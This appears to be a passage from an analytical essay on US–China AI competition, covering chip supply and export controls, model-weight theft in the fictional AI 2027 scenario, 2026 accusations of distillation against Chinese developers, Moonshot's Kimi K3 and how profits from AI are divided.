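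China also gets computing power from abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records offer some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

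Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling. Renting is a good option for a lawful company, but a thief would have to put the stolen weights on machines whose owner might find them.

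The United States has not applied its export controls consistently. In December 2025 it announced plans to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more capable chip than any it had approved before. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that regulatory delays then held up the shipments.

China has made real but slow progress on lithography. *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (DIGITIMES, 2026) relays reports that a Chinese DUV machine has entered mass production. But *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML.

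EUV is further away. Chinese engineers have built a prototype machine, and TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* gives an official target of 2028 for producing working chips with it, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* describes the machine as crude and built partly from salvaged components, and reports that its builders are struggling to match Zeiss's mirrors. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a separate EUV light source that produces 15 watts, compared with at least 250 in commercial machines. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production.

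### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario that combines a theft of model weights with an unequal supply of chips. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. China's leaders think they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, so they have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one.

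They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on AI methods. By August DeepCent has got the model working and trained it further, but is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, nearly all of it working for DeepCent, while OpenBrain has 20%.

The theft cuts DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain from six calendar months to two. But OpenBrain's AI systems have sped up its research on methods tenfold by June and 25-fold by August. At those speeds, two months of work equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary research, so DeepCent's knowledge is further behind OpenBrain's than it was before the theft.

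In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its latest model and 25% for experiments. A thief with half the chips could still run plenty of copies, but the copies would have fewer experiments to learn from. The scenario's supplement, *Compute Forecast*, bases its estimates for running these copies on memory speed instead of operations, for the reason given earlier.

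In the same scenario, Russian spies routinely steal research methods from American companies but gain little from them because Russia has no large AI project of its own.

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explains why China does as well as it does. The computing power in a single project is what counts, so a country with a small share of total computing power can partly make up for it by pooling its chips. The scenario puts China's share at 12% in mid-2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 10%, though the two figures may not cover the same chips.

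The group has revised its dates several times. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. The group's November 2026 update moved them much earlier, and all of its authors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

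These revisions concern when such AI will arrive and leave the theft in the scenario unchanged. The scenario illustrates how the two assets might combine, but it isn't evidence that they would, because both the theft and its result are invented.

### Who earns the rent

If computing power is the bottleneck, its suppliers should be taking much of the profit from AI, as they clearly were in 2024. Nvidia reported revenue of $130.5 billion for the financial year ending in January 2025, with a gross margin of about 75% and a net profit of $72.9 billion. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion.

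The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. A developer's loss includes the cost of training models it will sell later, so it may be earning a good margin on the models it already sells. Nvidia also profits from customers other than AI developers.

Since then, some of the rent has moved up the supply chain to memory makers. TrendForce put CXMT's gross margin at 87% in the second quarter of 2026, during the memory shortage. CXMT is not the most advanced memory maker, so this margin suggests that buyers were paying more for scarcity than for quality. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's leading chip because of the cost and limited supply.

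Rivals are also trying to take some of Nvidia's rent. Google designs its own AI chips with the American company Broadcom. Broadcom's shipments of these chips rose by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI. A developer that makes its own chips keeps the margin it would otherwise pay Nvidia, though it still has to buy memory.

In China, export controls have given Huawei something like a protected market. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI developers together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

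Stealing a model's weights would probably shift more of the rent to chip suppliers, because one more user would be bidding for the same number of chips. The thief can bid up prices only where he can buy, so under export controls much of the gain would go to smugglers and to Huawei.

### Guarding the secret or restricting the asset

A government that wants to stop a rival from profiting by theft can help developers protect their secrets, or it can restrict the chips needed to use those secrets. Suppose a thief has a 40% chance of getting a model's weights and would gain $1 billion from running them with all the chips he wanted. His expected gain is $400 million. Security that halves his chance of success reduces this by $200 million. If his gain is proportional to his computing power, halving his supply of chips has the same effect. Once either measure is in place, adding the other removes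 only $100 million more, so each can partly replace the other.

Security and export controls stop being substitutes when the thief's gain doesn't depend on scale. A thief who wants a few valuable answers could get them with a few hundred chips. No export control is likely to keep a determined government from having that many, so security is almost the only obstacle.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, another supplement to AI 2027, considers methods much harder to protect than weights. An important insight may fit in a kilobyte, while a model takes up about two terabytes. Dean estimates that around a thousand employees at a leading company know enough to repeat such insights from memory. But a method only multiplies the computing power its user already has, so chip restrictions directly reduce its value.

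| What the thief wants | Guarding the secret | Restricting chips |
|---|---|---|
| A few costly answers from stolen weights | The main protection | Very little effect |
| Millions of working copies | Works until the weights leak | Limits the number of copies |
| Faster AI research with a stolen model | Works until the weights leak | Limits copies and experiments |
| Better training with stolen methods | Difficult, because people remember them | Strong effect |

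Security usually fails all at once because nobody can recall a copied file, while chip restrictions tend to fail gradually as chips get past them. The restrictions can also be less complete in some years than in others, because old chips quickly lose importance. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a country that made 4% of the world's new computing power one year and didn't increase its output would make 1.6% the next. A thief therefore needs a continuing supply of chips, which is harder to hide than a single shipment.

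Chip restrictions also affect companies that have stolen nothing. They hold back a Chinese company that trains its own models or downloads open-weight ones, and they reduce American chip makers' sales. Securing models against theft has neither effect, but it doesn't limit the use of open-weight models. A government would rely more on security if it mainly feared theft, and more on chip restrictions if it wanted to slow a rival's whole AI industry.

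Restricting an asset also gives the other side a reason to retaliate. China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that China cut off supplies of rare-earth minerals and magnets to the United States, and that the American commerce secretary said renewed sales of Nvidia chips were necessary to restore those supplies.

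The most common objection to restrictions is that they push the target to build its own supply, and some evidence supports this. Stanciuc reports that Huawei is funding Chinese makers of lithography equipment and getting SMIC to use their machines. This would be harder if SMIC could buy whatever it wanted from ASML. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, which helps Huawei improve it. In one forecast, CXMT raises its HBM production capacity twentyfold between the end of 2025 and 2028.

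However, China wanted its own chip industry before the controls. It was already backing Jinhua's memory factory when the United States first restricted AI chips in 2022. If the House committee is right about Beijing's aims, China would keep building the industry even if Nvidia could sell there freely. The controls have probably sped up this effort more than they have changed its aim, by guaranteeing Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought better foreign products. Nobody can observe how much those suppliers would have invested without the controls.

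The new supply will also take a long time to arrive. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Even with very optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. A stolen model may be ahead of free models for only a few months, so restrictions can outlast the value of any one theft by years. Restrictions are less reliable against a government that keeps stealing methods while it builds its factories, because it can apply those methods once it has the chips.

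The debate in Washington is over whether to sell China enough chips to weaken Huawei's market. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that export controls should stay because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Selling more chips would give a thief computing power immediately, while the slowdown in China's chip industry that the sales are meant to cause might not happen. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, and considers a middle course more likely than either.

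## Distillation as a test of the framework

A developer can keep a model's weights secret, but it has to show the model's answers to paying customers. A rival who collects enough of these answers can train a new model on them, usually a smaller one. This is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the new one the student.

The Yale survey suggested that secrecy protects processes better than products. A model's training process stays inside the company, but each answer the model gives reveals a little of what the training achieved. Similarly, someone who reads thousands of worked solutions by a good mathematician can learn to solve similar problems without knowing how the mathematician studied. Protection against distillation is therefore loose, even if nobody has stolen the model's weights.

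The answers are also cheap to reuse. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told its reporters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Suppose an American model costs 10 cents an answer and a small local model costs 1 cent. A factory pays $10,000 for 100,000 American answers and $8,000 to train the local model on them. It then saves 9 cents per question, so it recovers its $18,000 after 200,000 questions.

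Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, including skills he hasn't discovered. A distiller gets only some of the skills that appear in the answers he collected, and he has usually paid for those answers.

Distillation is common around the world and not in itself illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's are similar, so a rival that distills their models may be breaking a contract. American officials argue that some distillation is also theft of intellectual property. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several AI experts replied that nobody owns copyright in a model's output. Chinese models now come with similar restrictions. Databricks, an American company that sells access to models from the Beijing developer Moonshot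 AI, forbids customers to distill them into competing products.

### What a copier still needs

The student model has to start as a capable base model that has already learned language and general knowledge from a huge amount of text. In a 2024 project that Reuters examined, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They could work with so few examples because Alibaba had already done the main training.

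By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 72-billion-parameter model would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. One chip running at the speed assumed earlier could do that many in less than nine hours, although the model would have to be split across several chips to fit in memory.

Training a large base model takes millions of times as much computation. The earlier illustrative model, with 200 billion active parameters, would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to learn from 30 trillion tokens, which would take 10,000 chips about 139 days. A copier who wants a cheap assistant can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, but matching the best American models requires a much stronger base model, which he may have to train himself.

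The distiller also needs engineers who can choose useful questions and discard bad answers. Alibaba's researchers, for example, refined and scored the material they got from OpenAI's models before training smaller Qwen models on it. Once the student model works, the distiller needs inference compute and customers, just as a thief with stolen weights does.

The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. East German planners faced a similar risk when they copied Western processes.

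### The accusations of 2026

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies allege that the six Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it made developing a leading model much quicker and cheaper.

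The amount of text doesn't show whether distillation was the core. Ten billion tokens would be one part in 3,000 of the 30 trillion in the example above. A small number of good examples late in training can matter far more than their volume suggests, but the agencies don't estimate how much the distilled text improved any model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's separate accusations against seven Chinese developers don't measure the improvement across the industry either.

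Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may mean DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but most of the listed models can't explain why the original R1 was so good.

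The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious use and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. This would tighten the appropriability regime somewhat, but honest customers mistaken for distillers would also get worse answers.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's AI to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no specific commitments.

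Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation in official documents, mainly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that the documents contain no instruction to companies to distill American models. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks said the US government saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

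### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in one set of coding tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) is more modest and concedes that K3 trails both models overall. The company published these scores, among others:

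| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, to build K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had been released on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record.

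Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable. At the speeds assumed above, training even the illustrative model in 15 days would take more than 90,000 chips. But a developer can spend months training its own base model and then train it on another model's answers near the end, a stage that could take only days. Moonshot may also have had longer than Xian suggested, since Axios dates Fable's release to June. The September advisory alleges that Moonshot also distilled several older American models from mid-2025 onwards, and the release dates don't rule that out.

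The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently tested how well K3 could attack computer systems, and the results gave the accusers some indirect support. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test of 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20.

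The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so much worse here than on general tests. Anthropic blocks advanced requests of this kind, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples for K3 to learn from. (The institutes had turned off these safeguards on the American models they tested.)

Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. Moonshot may have put little effort into K3's cyberattack skills, or K3 may be weaker on hard tasks that its developers had not prepared for. K3 did better than Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on these tests, so Moonshot had made some progress without many American answers to copy.

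Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports a White House official's claim that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips as well as distillation. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the claim. If the official is right, some of K3's success came from the chips, a complementary asset, and distillation accounts for less of it.

Moonshot also did its own research. It attributes K3's performance partly to two changes in how information moves through the model. K3 also activates only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, at a time. The company says that these changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up the programs that run on its chips.

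Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in September that Chinese developers distill American models and "can never get ahead of us". K3's scores on SWE Marathon and BrowseComp suggest this is too strong, although its developer, Moonshot, chose which results to publish and ran some of the tests itself. A student model can beat its teacher at particular tasks if its developer adds good training of its own.

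The most plausible account is that Moonshot designed and trained the base model itself and may have used answers from American models to improve it. Nobody outside the company knows how much those answers helped, because measuring their effect would require comparing K3 with the same model trained without them.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). UK AISI has put the gap for open-weight models from any country at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

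Gaps in test scores can look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. But if an American model scores 96 out of 100 and a Chinese one scores 90, the gap is about 6% even though the Chinese model makes two and a half times as many mistakes. These percentages tend to shrink as both countries' models approach a perfect score.

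The gap then widened on a harder test. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, and as of 8 December American models held all top ten places, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth, 18 points behind the leader. The gap was 4 points in January, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the firm has since given more weight to unpublished questions and to complex, multi-step tasks. Chinese models do worse on both. The new test probably doesn't explain all of the change, because the best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose by one.

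In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. That lag would be longer than the average since 2023 but well within the range that Epoch AI found.

### Who gained

Chinese developers have earned little so far compared with their American rivals. Z.AI, the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026). OpenAI's reported revenue for 2024 was about 35 times as large. Z.AI's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but it would have to keep doubling for about five more years to reach that level. Revenue isn't profit, though, and OpenAI was making a large loss.

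Z.AI's early shareholders did much better than the company's revenue would suggest. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to about $65 billion in mid-July. Like the share prices that Ceccagnoli studied, this market value reflects the profit investors expected.

Low prices brought Chinese developers customers but also limited their margins. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output for K3, which, according to Axios, costs 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model.

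A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper result. A model priced at $15 per million tokens that uses 100,000 tokens on a task costs $1.50, while one priced at $25 per million that needs only 40,000 tokens costs $1. By December, Artificial Analysis found that Z.AI's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. This comparison involves just two models, but Huxiu concludes that Chinese models have lost almost all of their price advantage.

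Publishing a model's weights makes it harder still to earn a good margin. Suppose a million tokens cost $6 to produce and Moonshot, as the only seller, sells a trillion tokens a month at $15 per million. Its profit is $9 million a month. If it publishes the weights and many cloud companies with the same costs offer the model, competition pushes the price down towards $6, Moonshot's profit almost disappears, and users get most of the benefit. If chips are scarce, though, the price stays well above $6 and the companies that own the chips keep the difference.

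K3 suits large cloud companies because few of its potential users could run it themselves. The file is 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. Moonshot was short of computing power and had to stop accepting new customers for a time after the launch, according to the technology blog Interconnected. It needed other companies' data centres to meet demand, much as Pilkington needed other glassmakers' factories.

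Like Pilkington, Moonshot turned to licensing. The licence on the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, applies a special condition to companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. They must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected expects Moonshot to get a share of revenue under these agreements. In the example, if cloud companies paid Moonshot 20% of their K3 revenue, the price would settle at about $7.50 per million tokens, leaving them $6 to cover their costs. Moonshot would collect the other $1.50, or $15 million a month if they sold ten trillion tokens a month. It would earn more than it did as the only seller, but only because other companies' data centres let it reach a market ten times as large.

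The licence also gives the American government an easier way to interfere. A cloud company that has signed a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it, so sanctions on Moonshot could stop the cloud company from selling K3. Merely downloading a file may not count as business that the government could forbid.

Moonshot could have kept K3 closed, but its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest. Alibaba has experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud service. Alibaba can do this more easily because it owns China's leading cloud business, the complementary asset that Moonshot has to find elsewhere.

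Companies that build applications gain a lot from open weights. Moonshot's licence lets them put K3 in their products without a separate agreement, though very large products must display its name. Internal use is free. Application builders can also choose among several suppliers of similar models. This is the position that Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier recommend, in which firms at the neighbouring stage of production compete for a company's business.

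### Prediction and rival explanations

Teece's framework correctly predicts that imitation will be quick when copying is this easy, and that imitators without complementary assets will earn poor profits. It also correctly suggests that much of the gain from open-weight models would go to users and to owners of scarce computing power.

By late 2026 American developers had lost a large share of use but kept most of the spending. A simple reading of the framework would also have predicted that they would lose their customers to cheaper imitators. American developers had lead time from the lag of several months, as well as sales forces and contracts that Chinese developers lacked. The framework allows for both advantages, but nobody could have used it to calculate in advance that they would outweigh lower prices.

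None of this is strong evidence about distillation itself, because we would expect the same division of profit if every Chinese developer had built its models independently. A company with a good model but few data centres has the same trouble making money from it however it got the model.

Chinese research skill explains some things that distillation doesn't, such as K3's new design and its lead on a few tests. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's advantage is its dozens of capable developers, compared with three leading ones in the United States. This may explain China's progress better than any one company's methods do. It may also help explain why the progress has brought little profit, since many similar suppliers drive down one another's prices.

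Published methods also account for some of the progress. Moonshot released K3's technical report and some of the software it uses to run models on many chips at once, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Other Chinese developers can lawfully learn from the report and software, as they can from published American research.

Lower costs are a better explanation for the use of Chinese models than for their quality. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts describe Chinese developers as giving up some performance for efficiency, while American developers spend heavily on computing power to maximize performance. If the prices from December are typical, that choice no longer makes Chinese models cheaper for difficult tasks.

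If distillation were the main reason for China's progress, the gap should widen when American developers make distillation harder. The gap did widen in the autumn, after the advisory, but American developers were also getting more help from their own models. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude had risen from less than 1% to 26%. Chinese developers were also still short of chips, so we can't tell from the timing which cause mattered most.

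A more informative test would compare Chinese developers' progress on skills that American models demonstrate to any customer with their progress on skills that American developers block. If progress slowed only on the blocked skills, distillation would look important. K3's weak results on cyberattacks are early evidence of this kind, but they come from a small set of tests on one model.
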